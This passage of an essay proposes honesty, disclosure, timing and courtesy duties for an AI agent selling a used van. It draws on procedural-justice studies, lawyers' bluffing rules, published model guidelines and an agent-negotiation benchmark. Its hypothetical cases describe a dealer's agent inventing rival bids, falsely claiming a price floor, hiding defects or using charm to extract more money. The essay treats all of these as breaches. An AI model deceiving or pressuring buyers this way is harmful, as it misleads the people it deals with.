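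The zero-sum result is the relevant one for the van. Students who felt well treated did not tend to get worse deals, which is reassuring, but they did not tend to get better ones either. Based on this study at least, a van buyer can't infer from decent treatment that the price is all right.

Both studies are correlational. The researchers measured how fair the students thought the process was, but did not assign them to fair or unfair processes. Students who were pleased with the settlement may have rated the process as fairer for that reason, which would explain some of the link between fairness and acceptance. Friendly students may also have given high ratings to everything. Controlling for how good the students thought their agreements were helps with the first problem, but not with the second.

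The lack of a link between perceived fairness and money among law students also may not carry over to AI negotiators. Law students who negotiate with one another have similar training, and neither side has practiced on thousands of earlier opponents. Courtesy could be harmless between them but still be profitable for a dealer whose agent is tuned to be as pleasant as possible while conceding as little as possible. An experiment could test this by varying how courteous the agent is and comparing what buyers pay.

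### What made a negotiation feel fair

Studies have reached different conclusions about what makes negotiators think a process is fair. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997), in *Procedural Context and Culture*, asked American and Japanese students to rate different ways of resolving a hypothetical dispute. The students relied more on neutrality and on recognition of their status, and less on trust, when judging two-party procedures than when judging procedures run by a third party. But Hollander-Blumoff and Tyler found that law students' perceptions of fairness were related to trust, voice and courtesy, and not significantly to neutrality.

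A later study, Hollander-Blumoff's *Formation of Procedural Justice Judgments in Legal Negotiation* (2016), used outside observers as well as questionnaires. First-year law students negotiated a dispute between a homeowner and a contractor, with arbitration as the fallback. The analysis covered 330 students individually and 148 pairs, and coders watched videos of 107 of the negotiations. Courtesy and respect most influenced whether students thought the process was fair, and the coders could identify behavior that went with those judgments. This is useful for an auditor because the record of a negotiation can then provide some evidence of whether people felt fairly treated.

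The same study found that appeals to apparently neutral benchmarks, such as legal authority, were associated with lower fairness ratings. Suppose the dealer's agent quotes a published price guide showing that similar vans sell for $7,500. That information could save the buyer $2,200, yet if the result carries over, she may think the process less fair than if the agent had simply been charming. High ratings can thus reward the wrong behavior even when people rate the process rather than the price.

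Disputes over building work also differ from ordinary sales because the parties have already fallen out. Hollander-Blumoff describes a simulated business negotiation by Brockner and colleagues (2000) in which people who thought the process was fairer were more eager to deal with the same person again. Kass (2008), in *Interactional justice, negotiator outcome satisfaction, and desire for future negotiations*, studied pairs of undergraduates and found that their own results and their perceptions of several kinds of fairness each had separate predictive value. These negotiations resemble the van sale more than a lawsuit does, but wanting to deal with someone again is different from accepting a poor price. A person who buys a van once in ten years may also care less about dealing with the same seller again.

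### When the other party is a machine

In all of these negotiations, both sides were people. Whether the effect holds when one side is a machine depends partly on why people care about fair process. Psychologists have three main explanations, and each leads to a different prediction about the dealer's AI.

Thibaut and Walker's instrumental explanation was that people want a fair process because they expect it to bring them a fair and favorable outcome. If that is right, it shouldn't matter in itself that the agent is a machine. The buyer will value the chance to mention the van across town as long as she thinks the agent might lower its price in response. If she believes the software won't lower the price, she won't value being able to speak, just as she wouldn't with a human salesman who can't give discounts.

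According to Lind and Tyler's group value explanation, people care about how others treat them because it shows where they stand. As Sivasubramaniam and Heuer describe it in *Decision Makers and Decision Recipients*, fair procedures show people that they are valued and respected members of a group that matters to them. A chatbot belongs to no such group, so its politeness should mean less to the buyer than a person's. But she might still take its manners as a sign of what the dealer thinks of her, in which case a rude bot could offend her as much as a rude salesman.

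Scholars disagree about whether this explanation applies even to human negotiators. Welsh has argued that it does not, because negotiation involves no authority whose treatment of the parties could show them where they stand. Hollander-Blumoff replies that people also learn about their standing from their peers, and that lawyers belong to a shared professional community. This reply is plausible for two lawyers who may meet again, but it hardly applies to a van buyer negotiating with software. Of the three explanations, this one gives the clearest reason to expect a weaker effect with a machine.

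The third is the fairness heuristic explanation, associated with Kees van den Bos and Lind. People would like to judge an outcome by comparing it with what others got, but they often don't know that, so they use how they were treated as a shortcut. This explanation doesn't require the other party to be human. The effect should persist with the dealer's AI whenever the buyer has no good way to judge the price, and should fade once she has seen what ten similar vans sold for. Hollander-Blumoff suggests that the shortcut may be especially important in negotiation, because settlements are often secret and good comparisons are scarce.

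Which of these explanations is right matters for the standard. If the group value explanation is right, a buyer who is glad the agent treated her decently has received something she values. If the fairness heuristic explanation is right, she may be glad only because she takes decent treatment as evidence of a decent price. In the honest sale at $9,700, she would then draw the wrong conclusion about the price, even though the agent said nothing false.

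### An experiment with an AI that allocates

Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, tested process and outcome together in an experiment where an AI made the decision. The 929 participants in Germany considered four hypothetical situations in which an AI allocated work tasks, working-time arrangements, garden plots or kindergarten places. Each time, they entered their preferences and then learned whether they had got what they wanted. The researchers randomly chose the two situations in which each participant got the desired option.

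The experiment also varied how much the AI's decision process was explained. One group saw no explanation, another saw a short list of the factors the AI had weighed, and the third saw a long technical account with a diagram of a neural network. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure and the outcome, their trust in the AI, their acceptance of the decision, and their willingness to use such a system.

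Participants who got what they wanted gave much higher ratings on all five measures. The explanation had no overall effect on any measure. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a model with an effect and a model without it. A value of 1 favors neither model. They had decided in advance to treat 5 or more as conclusive evidence for an effect and 0.2 or less as conclusive evidence against it. Every value for the explanation was 0.003 or lower.

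Following Brockner and Wiesenfeld, Esch and colleagues expected the explanation to matter more to people who did not get what they wanted. The Bayes factors for that interaction were all 0.013 or lower, which is again evidence against it. Explanations made some difference only in combination with both the outcome and how "mechanical" participants thought the task was, and only for two of the five measures. Bayes factors depend on which effect sizes the analysis treats as plausible beforehand, and allowing a very wide range favors the conclusion that there is no effect. Since Esch and colleagues used their software's default assumptions, the exact values deserve less weight than their direction.

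The experiment does not establish that people don't care about process when an AI decides, because it varied only one part of the process, an explanation of how the system worked. All participants had some voice because they could state their preferences, but none could have a mistake corrected. No comparison group had a human make the same decisions, so the experiment cannot show that a machine weakens the effect. Participants also knew that the decisions would not affect them, and they could not bargain.

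The result also does not settle which of the three explanations is right, because it is compatible with all of them. The description of how the AI worked gave participants no influence over their outcome, so it would have been of little use to someone who wants a fair process for instrumental reasons. A diagram of a neural network does little to show respect. Participants could see for themselves whether they had got their first choice, so they did not need the process as a shortcut.

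Participants who got what they wanted rated the procedure as fairer, even though the outcomes were assigned by chance. This shows that a good outcome can raise people's opinion of a process, at least in hypothetical cases. It is also a reason to suspect that part of the correlation between perceived fairness and acceptance in the negotiation studies of law students comes from people who judge the process by its result.

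### What a contented buyer can tell an auditor

Suppose the fair process effect is as strong in van sales as anywhere else. Two buyers each pay $9,700, one to an agent she believes was honest and the other to an agent she believes lied. In the invented ratings, the first gives the deal a 6 and the second gives it a 2. The division of the surplus can't explain this gap, because both buyers received $300 of the $4,000. An auditor who sees only that the first buyer is fairly content can't tell how much of her contentment is due to the price.

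The effect supports having procedural rules. People who accept an unwelcome award because the hearing was fair evidently care how the hearing is conducted. An agent that lies to a buyer or gives her no chance to speak can therefore deprive her of something she values, whatever price she pays. The effect also gives the dealer a business reason to treat buyers well, since they may be more willing to recommend him and keep to the agreement.

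Inferring "the price was fair" from "she accepted the price because the process was fair" requires the premise that a fair process makes any price fair. Defenders of a process-only standard have to establish that premise, and no amount of data on satisfaction can do so.

The buyer is the best judge of whether she would rather have the van than $9,700, but she doesn't know the lowest price the dealer would have accepted. Her satisfaction can therefore hide a poor deal, as the fairness ratings in Anthropic's office marketplace did.

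Acceptance may be least informative about the people who most need protection. In *The Relationship Between Justice and Status in Dispute Resolution*, Welsh discusses research suggesting that fair treatment matters most to lower-status negotiators and little to confident, high-status ones. She has long argued for procedural justice, but this worries her because people who are used to losing may settle for losing with dignity. If van buyers are similar, a dealer's agent could use courtesy to win the most goodwill from the buyers least likely to ask for a lower price. A marketplace operator would not detect this problem by comparing only satisfaction scores.

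## Separating duties of procedure, information and manner

A buyer who calls a process fair may mean that the agent was polite, that it explained its price, or that it gave her the weekend to think. An agent can do any of these without doing the others. If a standard requires only "a fair process", auditors have to guess which failures count, so the standard needs to list each duty separately. Organizational psychologists have developed such a list for employers, and much of it also applies to an agent selling a van.

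### From six criteria to four kinds of fairness

The psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six criteria for a fair procedure in *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?* (1980). A fair procedure applies the same rules to everyone and at all times. The people who run it set aside self-interest and prejudice, and they rely on accurate information. The procedure includes a way to correct bad decisions, and it considers the concerns of everyone it affects. It also meets basic ethical standards, which rule out deception and bribery.

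Leventhal had in mind people who allocate things to others, such as an employer setting pay. The dealer's agent can meet all of the criteria in some form, except that it cannot set aside self-interest.

In *Interactional Justice* (1986), Robert Bies and Joseph Moag argued that people also judge how someone treats them while carrying out a procedure. A recruiter can give every candidate the same interview and still be rude to one of them. Bies and Moag drew four requirements from what job candidates expected of recruiters: telling the truth, showing respect, asking only proper questions and justifying decisions.

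The organizational psychologist Jerald Greenberg later proposed separating truth and justification, which concern what a person learns, from respect and proper questions, which concern how others treat her. In *On the Dimensionality of Organizational Justice* (2001), Jason Colquitt tested whether people distinguish these two categories. He wrote 20 questions about four kinds of fairness. Distributive questions include whether the outcome reflects the person's effort. Procedural questions ask whether she could express her views and appeal the result. Interpersonal questions ask whether the person in charge was polite and avoided improper remarks, and informational questions ask whether he was candid and explained the procedures thoroughly.

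Colquitt gave the questions to university students and to employees of a car parts manufacturer. He then used confirmatory factor analysis, which compares how well different groupings of the questions explain the pattern of answers. In both samples, four groups fit better than any smaller number he tried. A single group would have fit about as well as four if people had only a general impression of being treated well or badly.

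There may be more than four kinds of fairness. Maharee-Lawler, Rodwell and Noblet, in *A step toward a common measure of organizational justice*, tested Colquitt's questions in the public sector and found support for his four kinds, but also signs of a separate one connected with voice. This makes sense for the van, since a buyer can have her say even when the rules keep changing. Factor analysis also shows only how people sort their impressions. Lying and refusing to explain are both informational failures, but an auditor should record them separately because the dealer would have to fix them differently.

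### One pay cut and two speeches

Greenberg (1990), in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, followed three factories in the American Midwest for 30 weeks. They belonged to the same company and made small mechanical parts. After losing two large contracts, the company cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of the factories instead of laying anyone off. Pay at the third stayed the same.

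At one factory, the company president spent about 90 minutes explaining the cut. He said he regretted it and that it would apply to everyone, including him. He showed charts of the company's cash flow and answered questions for about an hour. At the other factory, a vice president took about 15 minutes. He blamed the lost contracts, offered no apology, and said he would answer one or two questions before catching a plane. Greenberg assigned the two speeches to the factories at random.

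He measured theft as the share of inventory that the company could not account for. Headquarters staff who did not know his hypotheses counted the inventory every week. During the pay cut, the theft rate was 8.9% at the factory with the short speech, 5.7% at the one with the long speech, and 3.7% at the one where pay had not changed. The three rates did not differ significantly before the pay cut or after it ended.

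Resignations followed a similar pattern. Of the 13 people who quit during the pay cut, 12 worked at the factory with the short speech, almost a quarter of its workforce. Workers who heard the long speech did not rate their pay as less fair during the cut, although they had lost the same 15%.

Greenberg acknowledges that he cannot separate the effect of the president's explanations on theft from the effects of his regret, the additional questions he took and his rank above the vice president. When Greenberg played recordings of the speeches to 112 students, virtually all agreed that the president had given more information and shown more remorse. This confirms that the speeches differed in both respects, so a dealer cannot tell from the theft results whether his agent should explain more or apologize more.

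Another weakness of the design was that each speech was given at only one factory, so the figures could look the same if workers at one factory were more tolerant of stealing. Ten weekly counts from one factory are also not independent tests of a speech.

Greenberg (1993) varied information and considerate treatment separately in *Stealing in the Name of Justice*, the laboratory experiment on theft that Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed. Colquitt counts it as evidence that each has its own effect. The pay cut illustrates the effect the two can have together, but the evidence for separating them comes from other work.

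### What law students went by

The van buyer's position is more like that of Hollander-Blumoff's law students, who rated a negotiation as fairer mainly when it was courteous. Each student met a client, researched the law and negotiated for 45 minutes, then rated their own behavior and the other side's for voice, respect, trustworthiness and neutrality (Hollander-Blumoff, 2017, *Fairness Beyond the Adversary System*).

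Coders watching the videos looked for specific signs of each quality. They counted interruptions against voice and contentious behavior against respect. For trust, they noted lies and whether anyone volunteered damaging information. For neutrality, they noted references to benchmarks such as legal cases and industry standards.

Each of the four qualities was related to how fair the students thought the process was. When Hollander-Blumoff analyzed them together, respect and voice mattered most, trust mattered less, and neutrality least. A student's own courtesy predicted her fairness rating better than the courtesy she received did. If the same is true of van buyers, a satisfaction survey will partly measure how courteous the buyers themselves were.

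Whether a neutral benchmark lowered fairness ratings also depended on the benchmark. When students discussed what an arbitrator might decide, both sides thought the process less fair. When a student brought up the main legal doctrine, only her own rating fell. Discussing industry standards or the contract's wording had no effect on perceived fairness. A published price guide is more like an industry standard than a forecast of an arbitration award, so an agent that quotes one may lose less goodwill than the study's general conclusion suggests.

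The buyer's remark about the van across town is more like talk of arbitration, since both concern what happens if the negotiation fails. The remark may make both her and the dealer like the process less, even though it is her best argument for a lower price. This is a good reason not to weight duties by their effect on ratings. Doing so would put courtesy well above honesty, although the invented bidder can cost the buyer far more than a rude remark.

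### Language models dividing ten tokens

*Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Binkyte, 2025) applied the distinction between information and manner to negotiations between language models. Two agents running on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, had ten tokens to divide. Agent A proposed a split, and Agent B rated the proposal's tone and explanation from 1 to 5 before accepting or rejecting it.

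Binkyte varied four things. Agent A's tone was either respectful or dismissive, and its justification was either clear or vague. The agents either worked toward a shared goal or competed. The split was 5:5, 6:4 or 7:3, and Agent A got the larger share when the split was unequal. This makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 conditions, and Binkyte ran each five times, for 120 runs.

Binkyte writes that Agent B almost always rejected 7:3 splits. The appendix to the preprint, in which Binkyte gives the acceptance rate for every condition, lists no acceptances of 7:3 at all. Adding the shared-goal and competitive runs together gives the following numbers of acceptances out of ten:

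| Agent A's proposal | 5:5 | 6:4 | 7:3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful, clear justification | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Respectful, vague justification | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Dismissive, clear justification | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Dismissive, vague justification | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Agent B accepted every equal split offered in a respectful tone, whether or not Agent A justified it. It rejected 7 of the 20 equal splits offered in a dismissive tone. In one of those, Agent A announced the split and added that its own tasks were the most complex and critical. Agent B rated the explanation 4 out of 5 but rejected the offer as disrespectful. A clear justification helped mainly with 6:4 splits. Agent B accepted three of them, all from a respectful Agent A that gave clear reasons and shared a goal with Agent B.

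Binkyte concludes that tone matters more when agents share a goal, and that explanation matters more when they compete. She bases this on statistical models that predict acceptance from Agent B's ratings and the split. In one of them, a decision tree, tone had 30% of the weight when agents shared a goal and none when they competed. Explanation had 33% when they competed. The split had most of the weight in both cases.

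The counts do not support the contrast. Under a shared goal, Agent B accepted 13 of 30 respectful proposals and 8 of 30 dismissive ones. Under competition, it accepted 10 and 5. A respectful tone therefore added five acceptances in each context, and a clear justification added one. A standard should not set different duties for cooperative and competitive bargaining on this evidence, which comes from only five runs per condition.

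The instructions are also a problem. In the sample prompt, Binkyte told Agent B to assess how clear the justification was and how respectful the tone was, then decide based on perceived fairness. Binkyte points out that the agent was not told to consider only those two things, but a model that has just had to assess a proposal's tone may still reject a rude one because it is following instructions. Running the simulation again without the sentence about clarity and tone would show how much of the effect remains.

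The task also differs from the van sale. Agent B could not make a counteroffer, and the sample prompt mentioned no loss from rejecting. The van buyer, however, gives up $2,000 of surplus if she walks away from an $8,000 offer because the agent insulted her. Agent B also saw the whole division, which the buyer does not see, so its refusals of 7:3 splits are not evidence that she would reject a price of $9,700.

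When Agent A was respectful and gave clear reasons, Agent B rated its explanation 5 for equal splits but only about 4 for unequal ones. Agent A wrote new messages for each split, so its reasons may have been weaker when the split gave it more than half. But Agent B may also have lowered its rating because of the split itself. An auditor who uses a language model to grade explanations should therefore check whether changing only the price changes the grades.

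### Nine duties for an agent selling a van

The table lists duties for the dealer's agent drawn from the research, each with one rule and one way of breaking it. These are first drafts, and the rules on truth, disclosure and time especially need more exact wording.

| Duty | Rule for the agent | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Procedural** | | |
| Give the buyer a say | Respond to each point she raises about the van or its price before making another offer. | She mentions the van across town, and the agent repeats its last price. |
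| Apply the same rules throughout | Treat an accepted offer as equally binding on both sides. | The agent holds her to her $9,000 bid but withdraws its own $8,900 offer after she accepts. |
| Allow time | Keep every offer open until the next day. | The agent gives her five minutes. |
| Allow corrections | Recalculate the price if either side shows that it depends on a mistake. | She sends a photo of the odometer showing higher mileage, and the agent ignores it. |
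| **Informational** | | |
| Tell the truth | Mention only bids that appear in the dealer's log. | The agent invents a $9,600 bid. |
| Explain offers | Give the actual reasons for a price when she asks. | The agent says that the price is the price. |
| Disclose what must be disclosed | Report any accident in the dealer's file before she accepts. | The file records a crash, and the agent never mentions it. |
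| **Interpersonal** | | |
| Show respect | Do not belittle the buyer or her offer. | The agent tells her to take the bus if $9,000 is all she has. |
| Avoid pressure | Stop sending messages when she asks for a break. | She asks for an hour to think, and the agent writes six more times. |

Having a say, consistent rules and the correction of mistakes all come from Leventhal's list. Time to decide is not on that list or in Colquitt's questions, probably because an employer can set an employee's pay without her agreement. The van buyer does have to agree, so a short deadline can lead her to a decision she would not otherwise make.

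The agent must apply the same rules throughout, but it need not be neutral as a judge must. It may argue for a higher price, but it may not hold the buyer to promises while leaving the dealer free to break its own.

### Keeping one duty while breaking another

Suppose the buyer asks why the van costs $9,700. The agent thanks her for the question, apologizes, and says it can't discuss how the dealer sets prices. It has treated her with respect but broken the duty to explain. If she had asked for the dealer's lowest price, the same polite refusal would have broken neither duty, because the agent has to give reasons for its offers but does not have to reveal the dealer's limit.

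A rule that requires reasons can also lead an agent to make up respectable ones. The agent might tell the buyer that the price reflects the van's low mileage, even though the dealer's software set it by estimating what she would pay. An auditor can catch this only by comparing the transcript with how the software calculated the price.

In another negotiation, the agent sends the buyer the inspection report, the repair invoices and a list of comparable vans, then gives her five minutes to accept. Everything it has told her is true and clearly explained, but it has broken the duty to allow time. She can't read all the documents or call a mechanic before the offer expires, so they are of little use to her. An auditor should still record the failure under time rather than explanation, because the dealer needs to change only the deadline.

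If the agent justifies the deadline by saying that a wholesaler is collecting the van at five o'clock, and no wholesaler is coming, it has also broken the duty to tell the truth. If the wholesaler really is coming, the statement is true, but the buyer still has only five minutes. Whoever writes the standard has to decide whether a real deadline excuses giving the buyer so little time. A blanket exception would be easy to exploit, because the dealer could arrange for a wholesaler to come whenever he wants a quick answer.

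An agent can also be truthful and cruel. Suppose the buyer offers $7,000, and the agent replies that someone with her credit record can't be choosy. She may in fact have no other dealer willing to lend to her. The agent may explain its price fully, give her until the next day and come down to $8,000. It has still humiliated her, and no other duty on the list covers that.

The duty to allow corrections sometimes seems to conflict with the duty to treat accepted offers as binding. Suppose the agent offers the van for $7,900, the buyer accepts, and the dealer then discovers that the agent had looked up the wrong vehicle. The first duty favors the dealer and the second favors the buyer. The Toronto dealership was in a similar position when it withdrew Quinn's offer. The standard can settle this by letting either side withdraw over a demonstrable mistake until the buyer has paid, so the buyer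 could also withdraw if she had misread the mileage.

Because an agent can meet one of these duties and fail another, a single score for the whole process is misleading. Binkyte proposes a score that weights interpersonal and informational ratings equally by default. An agent that is perfectly polite but explains nothing might get 5 for manner and 1 for information, for a score of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3. An agent that is mediocre at both also gets 3, so the dealer couldn't tell from the score which problem to fix.

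A high informational rating doesn't prove honesty either. Binkyte bases informational fairness on clarity and plausibility for language models, whereas for people it rests on truthfulness and transparency. "Another buyer has offered $9,600, so I can't go below $9,700" is clear and plausible, so a rater who sees only the transcript might well give it full marks. The auditor still has to check the claim against the dealer's log, and should record a separate pass or fail for each duty so that politeness can't offset a lie.

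## Writing the rules on honesty, information, terms and time

An auditor can record a pass or a fail for each duty only if the rule behind it is exact. "Tell the truth" is too vague because it leaves open whether the dealer's agent may call $9,600 its lowest price when the dealer would take $6,000. American lawyers have a written rule on that point, which is more permissive than one might expect.

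### Lies about the van, the other bidder and the limit

If the agent tells the buyer that the van has done 60,000 miles when it has done 110,000, she misjudges what she is buying and may pay more than the van is worth to her. If the agent instead invents a rival bid of $9,600, she is right about the van but wrong about the lowest price the dealer would accept. A false claim that the dealer can't go below $9,600 has the same effect.

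Lawyers nevertheless treat an invented bid and a false limit differently. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct, which the states adapt for their own lawyers. Todd, writing for the District of Columbia Bar, quotes Rule 4.1, which forbids lawyers from knowingly telling others something false about the law or a material fact. Under Comment 2 to the rule, which relies on accepted conventions in negotiation, estimates of price or value ordinarily do not count as facts, and neither do a party's intentions about what settlement it would accept.

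The law firm Stinson illustrates Comment 2 with a lawyer trying to buy a business. His client has authorized him to pay up to $15 per share, and an expert has valued the shares at $15. He tells the other side that the shares are worth only $10 and that he will offer no more than $12. He believes neither statement, but both fall into categories that the comment exempts. PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"* applies the same comment to a lawyer who misstates the lowest figure a client would take.

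The exemption rests on how listeners understand such statements. Stinson takes the comment to imply that everyone in a negotiation expects nobody to rely on them. The Texas version, quoted in the Texas Center for Legal Ethics' *Ethics Question of the Month July 2020* (2020), similarly states that people may take a party's supposed intentions as negotiating positions rather than accurate statements of fact. On this reasoning, "$12 is all I will offer" is a move in the bargaining, like an opening bid, and an experienced listener knows to discount it.

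A listener who knows the convention will at least keep bargaining when a lawyer says that $12 is all he will offer, whereas she might stop if she took the figure as a fact. Some listeners may still believe such statements, since lawyers would have no reason to make them if nobody ever did.

Specific claims that someone could check get no such exemption. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* gives the examples of misstating a cost and claiming to have nonexistent evidence. The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (2024) treats a false cost figure as a lie about a material fact when the lawyer knows the real cost is only $20 per employee. An ethics committee, as described by the State Bar of Arizona, also counts the cost of another method of settlement and the availability of a witness as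 facts. Whether another bidder exists is a similar fact, so inventing a bid would breach the lawyers' rule. A false claim about the dealer's lowest price ordinarily would not, though it could cost the buyer just as much.

Rule 4.1 does not bind a van dealer, and he would have a weak case for borrowing its exemption. Two lawyers know the convention, but someone who buys a van once in ten years may not. She also has some reason to believe a software agent that says it can't go lower, because companies do program price floors into software. If she relies on the statement, the reason for exempting it no longer applies. A standard for agents that sell to the public should therefore treat a false statement about the seller's limit as a lie. An operator whose marketplace admits only professional traders could reasonably choose the lawyers' rule instead, as long as it tells them all that nobody vouches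 for statements about limits.

The stricter rule does the dealer little harm because his agent can decline to answer. But if the agent said "$9,600 is our lowest price" whenever that was true and refused to answer only when it could go lower, buyers would soon learn that a refusal means the price can drop. The agent should therefore give the same refusal for every van, even when a truthful answer would help the dealer.

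"This is my final offer" needs its own rule. An agent that says this at $9,700 and accepts $9,200 an hour later may have lied, or the dealer may have changed his mind, and an auditor can rarely tell which. It is easier to make the words binding, so that once the agent calls an offer final, it may not go lower with that buyer unless she raises a new fact about the van.

A standard for AI negotiators should also drop the word "knowingly". The State Bar of Arizona points out that the lawyers' rule requires actual knowledge, a stricter test than negligence. If a salesman enters an imaginary bid and the agent passes it on, the salesman has told the buyer nothing himself, and the agent has no information showing that the bid is false. A rule that covers only knowing lies could miss this case. It is simpler to hold the dealer responsible for any false statement his agent makes and then, in setting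 the penalty, to consider what he and his staff knew.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

The company that built the model may already have set a rule on honesty. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it to train them. Under it, Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation scenario" without representing that party's interests. The van buyer is therefore entitled to the truth and decent treatment, but not to a lower price.

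Anthropic also lets businesses restrict what Claude discusses when they plausibly have a legitimate reason. In its example, an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather, and Claude tells a customer who asks that it can't discuss it. An instruction to keep the dealer's limit private is similar, but an instruction to invent a bidder would require Claude to lie rather than withhold information.

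The van buyer's role in Anthropic's scheme is less clear. Claude acts on behalf of its principals, who include "users", meaning the people who write to Claude through a company's product. A buyer who chats with the dealer's agent fits that description, but she is also the other party in a negotiation, whom Claude should not represent. Anthropic tells Claude to use discernment when roles are unclear. The dealer should remove the ambiguity by stating in his instructions that the agent represents only him. The agent should still respect the entitlements that Anthropic gives users and that a business cannot override, even though it does not represent the buyer.

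OpenAI's equivalent is the *Model Spec* (2025), in which a user may be someone talking to a shop's customer service chatbot. OpenAI notes that users' goals may differ from those of the developer, the business that built the application. When their instructions conflict, the developer's have greater authority. OpenAI revised the document on October 29, 2026, and organized it around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. The revision keeps the ranking. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), developers direct their applications within OpenAI's limits, and users direct the model within limits set by developers. The van buyer is therefore a user, but she ranks below the dealer.

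The revised Spec also contains a case of bargaining with a third party, described in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. A user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 ticket-change fee waived by any means, and the airline's customer service says it makes exceptions only for bereaved travelers. Despite the user's order, ChatGPT may not lie to the airline by inventing a death in the family. It has to tell the user that it failed and ask whether he will pay. In another example, where ChatGPT's position is closer to a seller's, it may not push a paid subscription on free users who say they are short of money and need only coding advice and help with emails.

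In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases. The invented death has the same weakness. Hardly anyone would defend that lie, and the example doesn't settle whether an agent may falsely claim that $9,600 is its lowest price. Anthropic's sentence on negotiation doesn't settle this either, unless "honest" is read as ruling out bluffing.

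Anthropic and OpenAI agree that a model should not lie for its principal, and neither asks it to seek an equal split. They differ more in method. thezvi describes OpenAI's Spec as principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution emphasizes character. Anthropic says it generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, but acknowledges that rules make violations easier to identify. Auditors need rules for that reason. An instruction such as "Be considerate" may be a good way to train a model, but it doesn't let an auditor decide whether a particular message was a breach.

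A dealer also can't prove his agent is honest by pointing to either document. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports a similar admission from OpenAI about its current models. Some of the Spec's principles are also only defaults that users or developers can override.

### How much the agent has to tell the buyer

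An honest agent can still withhold a lot of information. The rules can require it only to avoid lies, or also to correct mistakes it notices, to disclose material defects without being asked, and finally to reveal the dealer's limit. Each duty gives the buyer more than the one before.

Suppose the dealer's file shows that the gearbox needs a $900 repair. The buyer would pay up to $10,000 for the van in good order, so her limit would be $9,100 if she knew about the repair. If the agent's only duty is not to lie, it can say nothing about the gearbox and sell her the van for $9,700. She then pays $600 more than the van is worth to her, so the usual defense of the honest sale at $9,700, that both sides gain from it, no longer applies.

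Under Comment 1 to Rule 4.1, which UT Law CLE quotes, a lawyer must be truthful but generally has no duty to volunteer relevant facts. However, in the version from the Kansas 16th Judicial District's *Rule 4.1*, a lawyer can also misrepresent something by affirming another person's false statement or by failing to act. Rule 4.1 requires disclosure when a lawyer would otherwise assist a client's crime or fraud, unless confidentiality forbids it. *Office of the General Counsel* adds that a lawyer may not settle a case without revealing that the client has died.

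If the buyer wrote, "At least the gearbox is sound," a duty to correct mistakes would require the agent to tell her that it isn't. OpenAI's August 2026 revision of the Spec addressed a related problem by clarifying how its models in general should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). But a duty to correct mistakes protects the buyer only if she happens to mention hers, so she wouldn't learn about the fault if she never thought about the gearbox.

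"Notice" is also hard to audit, because nobody can easily establish what a language model noticed. The rule can instead require the agent to correct any statement about the van in the conversation that the dealer's file contradicts, whoever made it, before the buyer accepts. The auditor then needs only the transcript and the file.

A duty to volunteer defects protects buyers who don't know what to ask. The rule needs to define a material defect, for example as any safety fault or anything that would cost $200 or more to repair. It also needs to require a minimum inspection, because if the agent has to report only what is in the file, the dealer can avoid disclosing a gearbox fault by not inspecting the gearbox.

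It makes sense to require this and still let the dealer keep his limit private, because the state of the gearbox determines what the van is worth to the buyer, and therefore whether she should buy it at all. The fact that the dealer would accept $6,000 affects only how the two of them divide the gain.

It is harder to set a rule for information about other sellers. If similar vans are selling for $7,500 nearby, that also changes how much she should be willing to pay. But she can look up asking prices herself, whereas the dealer may be the only person who knows about the gearbox. A reasonable rule is that the agent need not search for cheaper vans for her but may not deny that they exist.

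### What revealing the limit costs

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests what happens when an agent reveals its principal's limit. Its benchmark has 1,764 scenarios in which an AI agent negotiates for a person, for example over a refund, a medical bill or a sale. The benchmark checks whether the agent meets five duties that human agents owe their principals under American agency law: loyalty, staying within their authority, confidentiality, candor and diligence. Revealing the limit counts as a breach of confidentiality.

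The counterpart in these scenarios is a program that follows a fixed policy. It starts with a poor offer, improves it in steps, and goes further if the agent supplies useful evidence, such as a receipt. If the agent reveals its principal's limit, the program offers exactly that amount and stays there. Liu could therefore run the same negotiation with and without the revealing sentence and attribute the difference to that sentence.

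Liu scores each deal as (*v* − *r*) / (*v*\* − *r*), where *v* is the value of the deal to the principal, *r* is the principal's limit, and *v*\* is the best value that an agent could reach in that scenario without breaching a duty. For the van, *r* is $6,000. If the best price the agent could reach were $9,000, a sale at $8,100 would score $2,100 / $3,000 = 0.70. The score divides the dealer's gain by his gain at the best reachable price, not by the whole surplus of $4,000 between his limit and the buyer's limit of $10,000.

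A rule-based agent that supplied evidence and kept its principal's secrets scored 0.70 on average. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit and changed nothing else, the score fell to 0.00 and every deal was exactly at the limit.

The fall to zero results from how Liu programmed the counterpart, so it is a worst case. Liu notes that language models often fail to exploit a limit they know, and a human buyer might be too polite to try. The test still measures what an agent risks against a counterpart who does exploit it. Liu also made two language models state their limits when negotiating with the same program. Their scores fell by 0.30 and 0.32 in the scenarios where both runs ended in a deal and the model had not already revealed its limit.

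A van buyer who learns that the dealer's limit is $6,000 can offer that sum and wait, as Liu's program does. A duty to reveal the limit would in effect be a rule about price, and it could give the buyer far more than half the surplus. It would also give the dealer a strong reason to enter a false limit. If a rule's author wants only a fair process, the duty to disclose should cover material defects and nothing more. An author who wants an equal split should write a rule about the division and apply it to both sides.

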